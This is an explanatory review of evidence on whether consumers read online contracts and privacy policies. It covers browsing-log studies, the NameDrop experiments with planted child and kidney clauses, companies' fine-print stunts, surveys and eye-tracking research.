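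Scholars have often used this argument to oppose regulating contract terms, and some judges have reasoned similarly. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Easterbrook enforced a licence that the buyer said had been hidden, arguing that competition among sellers protects consumers and that judges should not rewrite the terms.

The argument depends on how many buyers read. Bakos and colleagues describe a numerical example from Schwartz and Wilde in which a third of buyers had to be informed, though elsewhere Bakos and colleagues put the example's figure at 20 to 30 per cent. They also doubt Schwartz and Wilde's evidence that markets generally have enough informed buyers. That evidence came from a study of American borrowers. Before a disclosure law took effect, 14 per cent could accurately state the interest rate on their loans, and afterwards 21 per cent could. The study concerned loans people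 already had, and the interest rate is probably the term borrowers notice most.

No single percentage is right for every market, because the share of readers needed depends on what a better term costs the seller. The model in the working paper becomes simple if an extra copy of the software costs almost nothing to supply, non-readers buy whatever the terms, and every reader refuses bad ones. Let p be the price, c the cost per sale of offering a better term, and r the share of buyers who read. With the better term, the seller earns p − c from every buyer. Without it, the seller earns p, but only from the non-readers. The better term is therefore worth offering only if

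p − c > (1 − r) × p, which simplifies to r > c ÷ p

The share of readers must be larger than the cost of the term as a fraction of the price. Bakos and colleagues estimated the cost for maintenance and support, one of the 23 important licence terms that Marotta-Wurgler had identified in earlier work. Forty companies that sold support separately charged an average of 29 per cent of the product's price for a year of it. The researchers assumed that providing it cost the seller about 20 per cent of the price, so about 20 per cent of buyers would have to read the licence, which is about 200 times the share in the logs.

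They also made a simpler calculation from the 3,534 cases in which a shopper began to check out. Only six of these shoppers had opened the licence, so a seller with bad terms would lose at most six sales. A better term would be worth offering only if it cost less than 0.17 per cent of the price, or about 11 cents on a program at the median price of $63.50. A year of support would cost nearly $13, so the seller would make more money by losing every reader than by offering it.

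The mechanism also requires readers to leave when they see bad terms, and the logs contain no sign that they did. Among shoppers who viewed at least five pages, 12 per cent of those who opened the licence checked out, compared with 9 per cent of those who didn't. The 12 per cent is again only six people, so the difference means little.

However, support is an awkward example, because most sellers already offered it. About three-quarters of the companies in Marotta-Wurgler's earlier sample included free support in their licences, most commonly for a year. The few buyers who read the licences could hardly have forced sellers to offer such an expensive term. Buyers may have learned about support from advertisements or reviews, or the sellers may have cared about their reputations. Bakos and colleagues conclude that an informed minority does not discipline sellers in this market, but they leave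 open whether reputation does. They mention Facebook, which changed its terms of use in February 2009 and eventually reversed course after a consumer website noticed and the national press covered the story. That kind of pressure needs only one attentive reader, but the press is unlikely to report on a small software firm's licence.

### Making the licence harder to miss

In 2009 the American Law Institute, which drafts model legal rules, approved principles for software contracts based on the view that more people would read licences if they were easier to find. The principles encourage sellers to post their licences online and to make buyers click "I agree" next to a box containing the text.

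In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler tested the idea using a month of browsing by 47,399 households at 81 software retailers. She compared clickwraps with "browsewraps", which are terms behind a link that buyers never have to click, and counted anyone who had the licence page open for a second as a reader. Between 0.1 and 1 per cent of shoppers read a licence at all, and they read clickwraps 0.36 per cent more often, averaged over six estimates. The 0.36 appears to be in percentage points, which would mean about four extra readers in every 1,000 shoppers. That may be a large increase on such a low base, but it is far below the 20 per cent in the earlier calculation.

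People read little even when the licence appears without a click. Sauro's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* examined logs from about 2,500 people who had agreed to give feedback to a large software company. The installer showed them the licence and required them to accept it before continuing. Half left the screen within 6 seconds, long enough to read about 25 words. Assuming a full reading takes at least two minutes, Sauro calculated with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 8 per cent of users read the whole licence. The true share may be far lower, because people may not have been reading all the time the licence was on screen.

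These results rule out access as the main obstacle, but researchers disagree slightly about what the main obstacle is. In the 2014 article, Bakos and colleagues blame the time and effort it takes to read and understand the terms, while Marotta-Wurgler emphasises how little shoppers expect to gain by reading. Shorter and simpler licences should attract more readers if time and effort are the problem, but shoppers who expect no benefit may ignore even a short licence.

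### Whether it is sensible not to read

Both explanations treat not reading as a reasonable decision. Most licence terms cover events buyers will probably never face, such as a lawsuit or a serious product failure. Buyers cannot negotiate, so all they can do about a bad term is refuse the product, and a competitor's licence may be no better. An established seller may also treat customers better than its contract requires, because it has a reputation to protect. The legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg argued that, given the time reading takes, most people would find it irrational to study a standard form.

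If this account is right, people should read more when they have more to gain or when reading is easier. The software logs partly support this prediction. Visitors opened licences more than four times as often at free-software sites as at retail sites when the researchers combined visits by month, perhaps because people suspect a catch in a free product. They were also more likely to open the licences of companies with lower revenues. In the statistical model, the odds were roughly 60 per cent lower for a company with ten times the revenue of another. However, the odds were higher for publicly traded companies than for private ones of similar revenue, which doesn't fit the idea that people trust familiar names.

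The evidence that older and richer shoppers read more is weaker. Both effects were positive in all six versions of the model but statistically significant in only one, which was based on five licence openings. It is also unclear in theory whether richer people should read more. They may understand legal language more easily, but their time is worth more, and Bakos and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

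Better evidence comes from an online experiment in *Experimental Evidence of the Relationship between Reading the Fine Print and Performance*. Participants spent almost three times longer on a contract when they had received less information about the deal from other sources. This suggests that people read less when they already know more about the deal, as the theory predicts.

Critics reply that not reading can be sensible for each buyer but bad for buyers as a group. Robert Hillman and Jeffrey Rachlinski pointed out that anyone who relies on other people to read contracts is a free rider, and that free riding leaves too few informed buyers to protect the rest. The economist Victor Goldberg added that a seller may earn more by exploiting non-readers than it loses when readers leave. Reputation may not stop this if buyers never discover how a company's licence differs from its advertising.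 Hillman and a co-author found that most of 100 publishers of top-selling software on Amazon offered warranties on their websites but disclaimed them in their licences.

Some evidence suggests that sellers don't exploit non-readers as much as they could. Marotta-Wurgler studied 647 licences and found that almost all were less favourable to buyers than the law's default rules, but that some offered more than the legal minimum. She also told NYU Law Magazine that, in a sample of over 500 software contracts, those that buyers could see only after paying were no worse than the others. This may be because sellers have other reasons to be fair, or because they have nothing to gain by hiding terms that nobody reads.

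American courts generally hold that buyers have a duty to read, so they treat buyers as having agreed to any reasonable term, even one they didn't read. Jensen and Potts found that every privacy policy they surveyed treated a visit to the site as consent, so people had to accept the policy before reading it. Ben-Shahar (2008) argues in *The Myth of the "Opportunity to Read" in Contract Law* that rules designed to give people more opportunity to read are useless because people don't take it. In four studies of contracts that involved deception, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found that clauses people had ignored when signing had a significant, harmful effect on them once they discovered the deception.

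*The No-Reading Problem* (2014) accepts that people won't read whole contracts and proposes that sellers warn them only about terms that are unexpected and unfavourable. A seller could enforce such a term only if it appeared in a warning box with a standard border. Terms that met or exceeded consumers' expectations would stay out of the box, so sellers would first have to find out what their customers thought they were agreeing to.

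## The NameDrop experiments: agreeing to give up a child or a kidney

To find out what people would agree to without knowing it, Jonathan Obar of York University in Toronto and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch of the University of Connecticut invented a social network, NameDrop, and hid outrageous terms in its documents. In one experiment, students who joined agreed to hand over their first-born child. In the other, part of the survey of older Americans described earlier, people who joined agreed to give up a kidney.

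### The invented network

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) recruited 543 undergraduates. According to CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children*, the students came from a large communication class at a university in the eastern United States. The researchers told them that their university was working with NameDrop and that they would do a "pre-launch evaluation" of the site. This cover story gave students no reason to think the study was about reading.

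On NameDrop's sign-up page, the students could either open the privacy policy or take a "quick join" clickwrap option. The terms of service came next and had no such shortcut, so every student had them on screen. The researchers adapted both documents from LinkedIn's and kept them about the same length. The technology news site htxt reports 7,977 words for the privacy policy and 4,316 for the terms.

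The terms contained two planted clauses. One allowed NameDrop to share any data with third parties, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic surveillance agency. According to UConn Today, the clause warned that this could affect a person's job prospects, bank loans and university admission. The other clause required users to give up their first-born child. Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* reproduces the wording, under which the child becomes the network's property and users without children remain bound until 2050. IBTimes UK calls this a Herod clause, meaning a condition nobody could accept, hidden in a contract to test whether anyone reads it.

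For the second experiment, in June 2017, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch recruited and paid 500 Americans aged 50 and over, with an average age of 58.7, through the survey company Qualtrics. They replaced the photographs of young people on NameDrop's front page with photographs of older ones and kept the story about a pre-launch evaluation. They told participants that signing up would require some basic personal information and that they could delete their accounts afterwards. The network was fictitious, and the university's ethics reviewers had approved the deception.

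Feedback on the first experiment suggested that the child clause would not suit older people, so the researchers replaced it with an "organ-assignment clause" in the payment section of the terms. It required users to give NameDrop a kidney within six months of signing up and to pay for the surgery. Anyone who could not spare a kidney would owe a substitute, such as a hand, an eyeball or an ear. The clause had its own descriptive heading and was about 130 words long, just under 3 per cent of the document.

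They moved the data-sharing clause into the privacy policy, where they also added one that let NameDrop switch on the camera or microphone of a user's device at any time without further warning. Only participants who opened the privacy policy could have seen either clause.

### What participants did

| | Students | Adults aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 543 | 500 |
| Skipped the privacy policy by clickwrap | 74% | 77.6% |
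| Mean time on privacy policy, if opened | 73 s | 70 s |
| Median time on privacy policy, if opened | 14 s | 24 s |
| Mean time on terms of service | 51 s | 81 s |
| Median time on terms of service | 14 s | 32 s |
| Accepted the privacy policy | 97% | 91.4% |
| Accepted the terms of service | 93% | 83.4% |
| Mentioned the child or organ clause | 9 people (1.7%) | 4 people (0.8%) |

The abstract of the published paper on the student experiment gives a mean time of 73 seconds on the privacy policy. The later article on older adults gives 76 seconds when it summarises that experiment, but the difference is too small to matter.

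The accounts differ more on how many students agreed. Sovern's post on a consumer-law blog and MediaPost's *Web Users Agree To Anything Online, Study Finds*, which both describe a draft from 2016, report that every student accepted the terms. The published abstract gives 93 per cent, so about 38 students refused. UConn Today states that 98 per cent of participants agreed to the planted clauses without raising concerns, which is impossible if 7 per cent refused. The 98 per cent is the share who "missed" the clauses, whether or not they agreed to the terms. Fortune (2016) overgeneralised another figure when it reported that 74 per cent of participants skip privacy policies whenever they are on a website, because the experiment measured only one decision about one invented site.

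Most people who accepted the privacy policy never saw it, so the acceptance rates need careful interpretation. Of the 457 older adults who accepted, 388 used the clickwrap without opening the policy. Of the 112 who opened it, 43 (38 per cent) refused it, though they may have been more cautious to begin with than those who didn't open it. The published percentages imply a much lower refusal rate among students who opened the policy, about one in nine.

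### The implied reading speeds

The reading speed needed to finish each document is its length divided by the time people spent on it. The last column shows how much a person could have read in the median time at Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute.

| Document | Words a minute at the mean time | Words a minute at the median time | Readable in the median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, privacy policy | 6,600 | 34,200 | 56 words (0.7%) |
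| Students, terms of service | 5,100 | 18,500 | 56 words (1.3%) |
| Older adults, privacy policy | 6,600 | 19,100 | 96 words (1.2%) |
| Older adults, terms of service | 3,500 | 9,000 | 125 words (2.6%) |

Nobody reads at these speeds. The slowest speed in the table is more than five times Carver's rate for scanning a page for a particular word, and almost twelve times the fast end of Brysbaert's range. The typical participant must have left nearly all of the text unread. The organ clause alone would take an average reader just over half a minute, about as long as the median participant had the entire terms open.

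The means are higher than the medians because a few people stayed much longer than the rest. Of the 500 older adults, 360 left the terms within a minute and 37 stayed for five minutes or more. The longest visit to the terms lasted 20.7 minutes, long enough to read every word at 229 words a minute. About 5 per cent of those who opened the privacy policy stayed for five minutes. The longest visit to it lasted 27.4 minutes, long enough for a fast reader to finish it at 282 words a minute. Some people may have read a whole document, but very few.

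Participants saw the policy only if they selected "Click here to read NameDrop's privacy policy". Of the 112 who did, 87 still left within a minute.

The older adults also had a reason to hurry. They were taking a paid survey that took 23 minutes on average, including a long set of questions about their habits. Reading NameDrop's two documents in full would have taken 42 to 71 minutes.

### Whether people missed the clauses

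After the older adults had accepted or refused both documents, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked them an open question about any concerns they had with the documents, to find out who had noticed the planted clauses. Two trained coders sorted the answers. Four people mentioned the organ clause, and the researchers inferred that the other 496 had probably not noticed it. The people counted as missing a clause are therefore those who did not mention it in their answers.

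Some people may have noticed the clause and not mentioned it. Typing an explanation takes effort, and 354 of the 500 participants raised no concern. The refusals also suggest this, because 83 people refused the terms and at most four of them can have cited the organ clause. If all 83 refused because of the clause, then 16.6 per cent noticed it, about twenty times the published share. Even that is not a firm upper limit, since people can notice a clause and accept it anyway. Sovern reports that all nine students who complained about the child clause signed up regardless, although this comes from the draft in which nobody refused. Those nine had evidently read at least one clause, although MediaPost took the unanimous agreement as strong evidence that no student had read the terms.

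Reading times can partly test whether people refused because they had found something alarming. If they had, they should have spent longer on the documents than those who accepted. Students who declined did spend longer, by 90 seconds on the terms and 30 seconds on the privacy policy. Since the overall mean for the terms was 51 seconds, students who accepted must have averaged about 45 seconds and those who declined about 135. A person can read only an eighth of the terms in 135 seconds, though that makes them more likely to come across a strange clause.

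The older adults did not follow this pattern. Those who refused the terms had spent no longer on them than those who accepted (p = 0.78). For the privacy policy, the difference was close to statistically significant (p = 0.06), but the wording of the result suggests that those who accepted had spent longer. Most of these refusals probably had little to do with the documents' contents. NameDrop's front page made it look like a competitor of LinkedIn, and a person near retirement might turn down any such site. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch concede that an employment site may have mattered little to this group.

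On this reading, the share of older adults who noticed the organ clause is closer to 0.8 per cent than to 16.6 per cent. The evidence isn't conclusive, because someone who happened on the word "kidney" while scrolling could have refused at once, and a few such quick refusals would hide any difference in the averages. But the short visits make it unlikely that most people found a clause in the middle of a long document, and this evidence doesn't depend on what participants chose to write down.

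The results for the two clauses in the older adults' privacy policy are harder to interpret. One person mentioned the camera and microphone, and nobody mentioned the NSA. These counts should be compared with the 112 participants who opened the policy rather than all 500, because the other 388 skipped it and could not have seen either clause. In addition, 43 people expressed some concern about privacy or the handling of data, mostly in general terms, and a few of them may have had the planted clauses in mind.

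If participants didn't mention a clause, that is also weaker evidence that they missed it when the clause is ordinary than when it is absurd. Someone who read that a social network shares data with third parties might have thought this normal and not mentioned it, and the researchers would have counted that person as having missed the clause.

### A click without consequences

Participants lost nothing by agreeing to NameDrop's terms. They were evaluating a site that had not launched, and they could delete their accounts. The survey let them continue whether they agreed or refused, though they may not have known this when they chose. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch acknowledge that participants knew they were in an academic study and may have trusted the university enough to accept the documents without reading them closely. But they argue that trust also affects decisions outside studies, because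 people join services that friends and colleagues recommend, and universities routinely ask people to accept email and teaching software that threatens their privacy.

That reply addresses trust but not the low stakes. The software logs are better evidence on that point, because those shoppers had their own money at stake. If low stakes were the main reason people didn't read, the shoppers should have opened the documents more often than the participants in the experiment, but they opened them far less.

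Participants may also have known that the clauses could not bind them. *Zuboff Terms of Service* (2020), a post about American contract law, argues that people exaggerate companies' power to impose any term they like without telling users or giving them a choice. People who believe that courts will strike out monstrous terms have less reason to look for them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch agree that no company could legally demand an organ, but argue that if 417 of 500 people accept such a clause, people could also accept harmful terms that are legal.

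This inference from an absurd clause to lawful ones holds only for participants who didn't notice the absurd clause. If people saw it and laughed, their reaction doesn't show how they would treat a harsh but enforceable term. For the majority, who hardly looked at the document, the inference is reasonable, because a person who accepts a contract without reading it accepts the enforceable clauses along with the rest. Under the duty to read, an American court would generally hold them to any reasonable term. The organ clause is more vivid, but the clauses about data and cameras are closer to the risks people run.

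In the 2016 draft, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch argued that if students of communication did not bother to read the policies, the general public probably would not either. That is a guess, since students may be unusually impatient to join a network. The older adults were a harder test of the claim, because earlier surveys had found that people over 50 worry about privacy and are more likely than younger people to say they read policies. The older adults skipped the privacy policy slightly more often than the students did, but their median time on the terms was about twice as long, and they refused the terms more than twice as often.

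The older sample does not represent Americans over 50, because three-quarters of the participants were women and most were at the younger end of the age range. The same team ran both experiments with the same invented company and much of the same text, so any flaw in the method would affect both. The second experiment shows that the result does not depend on participants' age, but it is not an independent replication.

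### Why people skip the documents

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar's (2016) submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, quotes a student who found it a "hassle" to deal with pages about privacy when the site offered "something much more interesting". Older adults wrote that they were busy, excited to start exploring, and in the habit of ignoring policies. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch conclude that people regard the documents as a nuisance on the way to what they came for. Obar cites the legal scholar Daniel Solove's comparison of privacy policies to homework, and adds that students often go on social networks to escape their homework.

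The student experiment also linked reading to information overload, the feeling of having more information than one can handle. Students who reported more overload were less likely to read terms of service when they signed up and when the terms changed, and less likely to read privacy policies when those changed. NameDrop's documents never changed, so at least the findings about changes must rest on what students said about their habits. Such statements are unreliable, as the older adults' answers showed. Coders classed 185 of them as people who rarely or never joined a site without reading the terms. Only 112 participants opened NameDrop's privacy policy, so at least 73 of those 185 had just skipped it. The question they answered was about terms of service rather than privacy policies, but that difference hardly explains the contradiction.

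Participants mentioned length and difficulty less often than might be expected. In the open question about concerns, 39 of the older adults complained that the documents were too long and 16 that they were too complex. Obar told the privacy commissioner that making policies shorter, fewer, simpler or more accessible would not solve the problem on its own, because people's attitude to notices would also have to change. A reform that only shortened policies would still leave users with a document to get past before they reached the site.

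Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch place much of the blame on the companies. Their 2018 article *The Clickwrap* argues that the usual layout hurries people past the policies and leads them to see joining as important and the policies as unimportant. They call this agenda-setting, by analogy with how news media influence what the public thinks about. The button keeps users in a "buying mood" and moves them towards the parts of the service that make money. Obar told YFile, York University's news service, that clickwrap designs are a primary reason people ignore policies.

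The NameDrop experiments cannot confirm this, because they gave every participant the same choice, with no other design for comparison. The version for older adults also made the policy easier to notice than a real sign-up page would. The button in the picture did not work, so participants chose between two options listed below it, one to sign up and one to read the policy. On a real site, the link to the policy would be smaller. That may be why 22 per cent opened NameDrop's policy, whereas none of the 120 participants in an earlier experiment by Groom and Calo, which used an invented search engine, clicked the link to its policy.

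The terms of service give some idea of what would happen without a clickwrap. *Getting a Bad Wrap* (2025), a law review article on online contracts in California, distinguishes sign-in wraps, in which signing up for a service counts as agreement, from scrollwraps, which make users scroll to the bottom of the text before they can continue. NameDrop's privacy policy worked like a sign-in wrap. Its terms were closer to a scrollwrap, because the buttons for agreeing and refusing came at the end of the text. Every participant was therefore shown the terms, and the median student left after 14 seconds. Clickwraps can explain why people don't open a document, but not why they spend so little time on one that is already open.

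Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch want companies to change clickwraps and simplify their policies, but they doubt that current law will make companies do so. They note that the GDPR accepts a ticked box as consent and says that requests for consent should not unnecessarily disrupt the use of a service. Obar himself suggests that governments or intermediaries could help people manage their privacy, as support services help millions of Canadians manage complicated financial records every year at tax time. He acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, since the law requires people to file their taxes but not to manage their privacy.

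## Odd clauses planted in real contracts

NameDrop's participants knew that they were in a study and lost nothing by agreeing to its terms. Several companies and one British campaigner have hidden odd clauses in live documents, where customers and visitors did not know they were being tested. Some clauses offered a reward to whoever read them, and others claimed something absurd from everyone who agreed. The results agree with those of the experiments, but nearly all the numbers come from the organisers, and journalists have misreported some of the most popular ones.

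### Hidden rewards

PC Pitstop, an American company that sells PC tune-up software, hid an offer in the licence of a $30 program called Optimize. Ayres and Schwartz quote the clause in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*. It promised "special consideration which may include financial compensation" to a limited number of customers who read it and got in touch. According to PC Pitstop's *February 2005 Newsletter*, it took five months and more than 3,000 sales before a customer named Doug Heckman asked about the clause and received $1,000. The technology columnist Larry Magid says it took four months in PC Pitstop's *It Pays To Read License Agreements*, and later writers have mostly copied his figure. The company still gave five months when it publicised the experiment again seven years later.

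Squaremouth, a travel insurance comparison site in Florida, hid a $10,000 prize in its policy documents on 11 February 2019 and expected the contest to last a year (Squaremouth, 2019). Donelan Andrews, a teacher of consumer economics in Georgia, won it in 23 hours. Florida Trend reported that the clause was between legal terms on page seven of a document of nearly 4,000 words. Reading the whole document would take about 17 minutes at Brysbaert's average speed. The company had sold only 73 policies containing the clause by the time Andrews wrote in, a spokesperson said in The Western Journal's *Woman Wins $10,000 After Reading the Fine Print of Her Insurance Policy*.

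Andrews was an unusual customer, since she says she reads every contract she signs. Insurance buyers also have more reason to read than most people who click "I agree". They can study the policy after paying, and Squaremouth lets them cancel for a full refund if they dislike it.

In February 2024 Dan Neidle, who heads the British tax non-profit Tax Policy Associates, added a sentence to its website's privacy policy promising a bottle of good wine to the first person to read it. He was protesting against the rule that even a tiny coffee shop must have a privacy policy. Someone claimed the wine in May, but Neidle said the winner had "kind of cheated", because they were writing a privacy policy of their own and looking for examples to follow. BBC News' *Free wine hidden in small print claimed after three months* reports that he had tried something similar when the organisation launched, more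 than two years earlier, and had waited four months for someone to claim the prize. Consumer sites still retell the story, as Mouse Print's *Sometimes Good News Is Buried in the Fine Print* (2025) did, but it provides no evidence that any ordinary visitor read the policy between February and May.

### Souls, children and community service

Gamestation, a British video-game retailer, changed its online terms for April Fools' Day 2010. Anyone who ordered on 1 April gave the company an option on their "immortal soul", and Gamestation reserved the right to serve notice in letters of fire six feet high. Customers could cancel the clause by clicking a link, which led to a page offering a £5 voucher. According to Out-Law News' *Nobody reads terms and conditions* (2010), a company spokesman said that 7,500 people bought something that day and none of them clicked the link.

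Another version of the story is at least as common. In Silicon UK's *Games Reseller Buys 7500 Immortal Souls*, the clause stayed up for two weeks, 88 per cent of buyers accepted it, and 12 per cent spotted it and opted out. bit-tech's *GameStation* gives the same percentages. The percentages almost certainly come from research that Gamestation did before the stunt. Skinner (2010), in *Your soul is mine*, reproduces the press release, in which the company reports that more than 88 per cent of the British public don't read a website's terms and announces the soul clause in response. Out-Law News also traces the 12 per cent to the earlier research. An opt-out rate of 12 per cent would also be about seventy times the highest rate at which software shoppers opened a licence in the study by Bakos and colleagues.

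The figure of 7,500 is doubtful too. *GameStation Collects Souls As Payment* (TheSixthAxis, 2010) reported that before the stunt, Gamestation's online manager predicted from an average day's trading that the company would collect "hundreds of souls". Spread over two weeks, 7,500 orders would be about 540 a day, which fits his prediction and Silicon UK's account. But TheSixthAxis published the figure on 6 April, and the clause covered only orders placed on 1 April. The number of people who accepted could be anywhere from several hundred to 7,500.

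F-Secure's *Tainted Love* (2014) describes how researchers working for the Finnish security company set up a free Wi-Fi hotspot in a café in London's Docklands. To connect, people had to accept terms under which they gave up their first-born child. F-Secure's *Terms of Service* (2014) gives the full wording, which also let the company take a childless user's "most beloved pet" instead. Six people signed up before the researchers removed the page after about an hour and a half. F-Secure's lawyer advised that no court would enforce the clause, because selling children for free services is contrary to public policy.

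The report doesn't give the number of people who saw the terms and turned back, so the six people who accepted don't give an acceptance rate. Its larger number, about 250 devices detected in half an hour, comes from a second site near the Houses of Parliament, which the researchers visited after disabling the terms page. *Britons sign away first-born children for free wifi* (2014) wrongly describes Londoners agreeing to the terms at both places. F-Secure made the mistake easy by listing the six users in a graphic headed "What happened in 30 minutes?"

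In the largest stunt, Purple, a Manchester company that runs Wi-Fi hotspots for shops, restaurants and other venues, added a "Community Service Clause" to the terms on its own hotspots from 19 June to 2 July 2017. Users agreed that Purple could require 1,000 hours of work from them, such as cleaning portable toilets, hugging stray cats and painting snail shells. According to the company's press release, carried in TMCnet's *22,275 Unwittingly Agree to Clean Toilets in Return for Free WiFi* (2017), 22,275 people in 32 countries accepted. Purple offered a prize to anyone who flagged the clause, and one person did.

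One person in 22,275 is 0.0045 per cent. Purple's announcement, *22,000 people agreed to community service for free WiFi* (Ellor, 2017), gave 0.000045 per cent, a hundred times too small, and The Independent repeated the error in *Tens of thousands unwittingly sign up to clean toilets and unblock sewers*. Purple has since added the correct percentage at the top of its page but left the wrong one in the text below.

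| Organisation | Clause | People who accepted | People known to have noticed | Time | Who reported the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC Pitstop, by 2005 | Unspecified reward for getting in touch | Over 3,000 sales | 1 | 5 months (4 in Magid's column) | The company, in its PC Pitstop newsletter |
| Gamestation, 2010 | The customer's soul | 7,500 claimed; possibly far fewer | 0 (12% in doubtful accounts) | 1 day (2 weeks in one account) | The company, through Out-Law News |
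| F-Secure, 2014 | First-born child or pet | 6 | Unknown | About 90 minutes | The company, in its F-Secure report |
| Purple, 2017 | 1,000 hours of community service | 22,275 | 1 | 2 weeks | The company, through TMCnet |
| Squaremouth, 2019 | $10,000 prize | 73 policies sold | 1 | 23 hours | The company; The Western Journal for the 73 |
| Tax Policy Associates, 2024 | Bottle of wine | Unknown | 1 | 3 months | Neidle, to BBC News |

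### Why one claim doesn't count the readers

It is tempting to conclude from PC Pitstop's stunt that one customer in 3,000 read the licence. But a prize for the first claimant measures how long it takes for someone to claim, and that depends heavily on luck. Suppose that a share q of customers would notice the clause and ask for the reward. Then

chance of no claim among n customers = (1 − q)ⁿ

PC Pitstop's first claim, after 3,000 customers, is compatible with a claim rate anywhere from one in 800 customers to one in 120,000. At the higher rate, the company would have had only about one chance in forty of reaching 3,000 customers without a claim. At the lower rate, it would have had only about one chance in forty of receiving a claim that early. The same calculation for Squaremouth's 73 policies gives a range from one in 20 to one in 2,900. If customers of both companies were equally likely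 to claim, a gap as wide as the one between 73 and 3,000 would still arise by chance about one time in twenty.

The share of people who claim a reward is also smaller than the share who read the clause. A claimant has to open the document, reach the clause, believe it and take the trouble to write. PC Pitstop named no sum of money, so a customer could have read the offer and decided it wasn't worth an email. The person who found Neidle's clause wrote in despite assuming that somebody else had already claimed the wine, but others may have assumed the same and said nothing.

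In the software logs, 0.17 per cent of shoppers who began to check out had opened the licence. At that rate, about five of PC Pitstop's 3,000 buyers would have opened it. Most of those five would have closed it before reaching the end, so one claim is about what we would expect. The stunt is much too imprecise to improve on the estimate from the logs.

Purple's result is more precise, because the prize stayed open to all 22,275 users for the full two weeks. If more than about 0.025 per cent of people would flag such a clause, Purple would very probably have heard from more than one. But some of Purple's users, like some of NameDrop's, may have noticed the clause and accepted it anyway. MediaPost's *Look at the fine print* suggested that some Gamestation buyers probably took the clause as a joke. Gamestation's customers had even less reason to react, since the clause didn't mention the voucher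 and they would learn of it only after clicking the link, so the fact that nobody clicked doesn't prove that nobody read the clause.

### What the stunts add to the experiments

The stunts are useful mainly because they involved people in their everyday lives. Gamestation's and PC Pitstop's customers were spending their own money, so the main objection to the NameDrop experiments doesn't apply to them. However, only the purchases had real stakes. Gamestation emailed its customers to cancel its claim on their souls, and Purple assured its users that it would not make them clean anything.

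A reward also gives readers a reason to speak up, which NameDrop's open question did not. Squaremouth's $10,000 did this best, because the clause named a large sum and told readers how to claim it. The prize was won quickly, which suggests that even a small number of insurance buyers includes a few careful readers, but we can't tell how common they are from one teacher who reads everything.

None of the stunts had a comparison group, so they don't show whether the length of the document or the place of the clause affects how many people notice it. After its stunt, Purple cut its privacy policy from 1,600 words to 260, which reduces the reading time from almost seven minutes to just over one. It could have tested whether the shorter policy attracted more readers by planting a clause in both versions, but Ellor wrote only that people "should be more open to reviewing the terms".

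The organisers also stood to gain from publicity. Purple announced its result on the day it declared itself the first Wi-Fi provider to comply with the GDPR, and the page now offers a tool for checking other companies' terms and invites readers to book a demonstration. F-Secure published its findings with advice on staying safe on public Wi-Fi. News organisations generally repeated the companies' figures, as AP's *Teacher wins 10k for reading fine print in insurance policy* did with Squaremouth's statement. Other stunts may have gone unreported because customers spotted the clause within minutes, leaving the company with less to announce. Squaremouth is a partial exception, since its prize-winner made good publicity even though she spoiled the plan.

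### Deloitte's survey and ProPrivacy's test

Accounts of these stunts often also cite a 2017 survey of mobile phone users by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that 91 per cent of about 2,000 American adults accept legal terms without reading them, rising to 97 per cent of those aged 18 to 34. These figures are self-reported, and nobody tested them by planting a clause. Deloitte's *Frequency of accepting terms and conditions without reading them*, from the British edition, shows that the survey asked how often, if at all, people accepted terms unread when they installed apps or updates, joined Wi-Fi hotspots or signed up to online services. Someone who reads some documents and skips others could truthfully be counted among those who accept terms unread, so the 91 per cent figure doesn't mean that 91 per cent of documents go unread.

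Digital Journal's *Report finds only 1 percent reads 'Terms & Conditions'* reports that 99 per cent of respondents to a survey by ProPrivacy, a website about online privacy, agreed to absurd conditions. They gave away the naming rights to their first-born child and the airspace above their homes, and let their mothers see their browsing history. The headline equates the 1 per cent who refused with those who read the conditions, but some respondents may have read them and agreed for fun, and others may have refused without reading. Because the respondents were answering a survey, the result is more like those of the experiments than those of the stunts on real customers.

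Writers have mixed up these results. Fox Business' *Do you read terms and services?* follows Deloitte's 91 per cent with an online experiment in which "nearly 99 percent of adults" agreed to give up their first-born child to use a new social media platform. ProPrivacy's respondents gave up only the right to name the child, while 93 per cent of NameDrop's students agreed to give up the child itself.

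## What eye-tracking shows about skimming

Logs and planted clauses show that most people leave a policy or contract long before they could have finished reading it, but they don't show what people look at before leaving. Someone who has a page open for half a minute might read the first paragraph, skim the headings or just look for the button. Researchers can tell these apart by recording where the person's eyes go.

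### How an eye-tracker follows a reader

Before an eye-tracking experiment, the participant looks at a series of dots, usually nine or ten, so that the software can match eye positions to known points on the screen. The researcher marks parts of the page, such as individual paragraphs, as areas of interest, then counts the fixations and adds up the dwell time in each.

Eye-tracking is less precise than the coloured heat maps in published papers suggest. *Look Before You Authorize* (Javed and Shehab, 2017) studied permission dialogs with a tracker accurate to about half a degree of visual angle. At a normal distance from the screen, that is about half a centimetre, roughly the height of a line of text. A tracker like this can show which paragraph a person was looking at, but not always which line.

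Eye movements are also a poor guide to what readers think of a text. In *Use of a quantitative data report in a hypothetical decision scenario*, a laboratory study of current and future health policymakers, participants rated how understandable and helpful each section of a report was, and their ratings hardly correlated with the eye-tracking measures. They gave about equal time to every part of the report, so people don't skim everything, at least when they have a decision to make and are being observed.

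### How skimmers choose what to read

Skimmers are selective about where they look. In *Text Skimming* (2009), Geoffrey Duggan and Stephen Payne compared people who skimmed a whole text with people who read at their normal pace and got only halfway through in the same time. The skimmers later recognised more of the important sentences, but they did no better on minor details or on inferences from the text. Skimming had no advantage over reading only the first or second half of every paragraph. When the researchers arranged the text as linked pages, like a website, the benefit of skimming depended on how easily people could move between pages.

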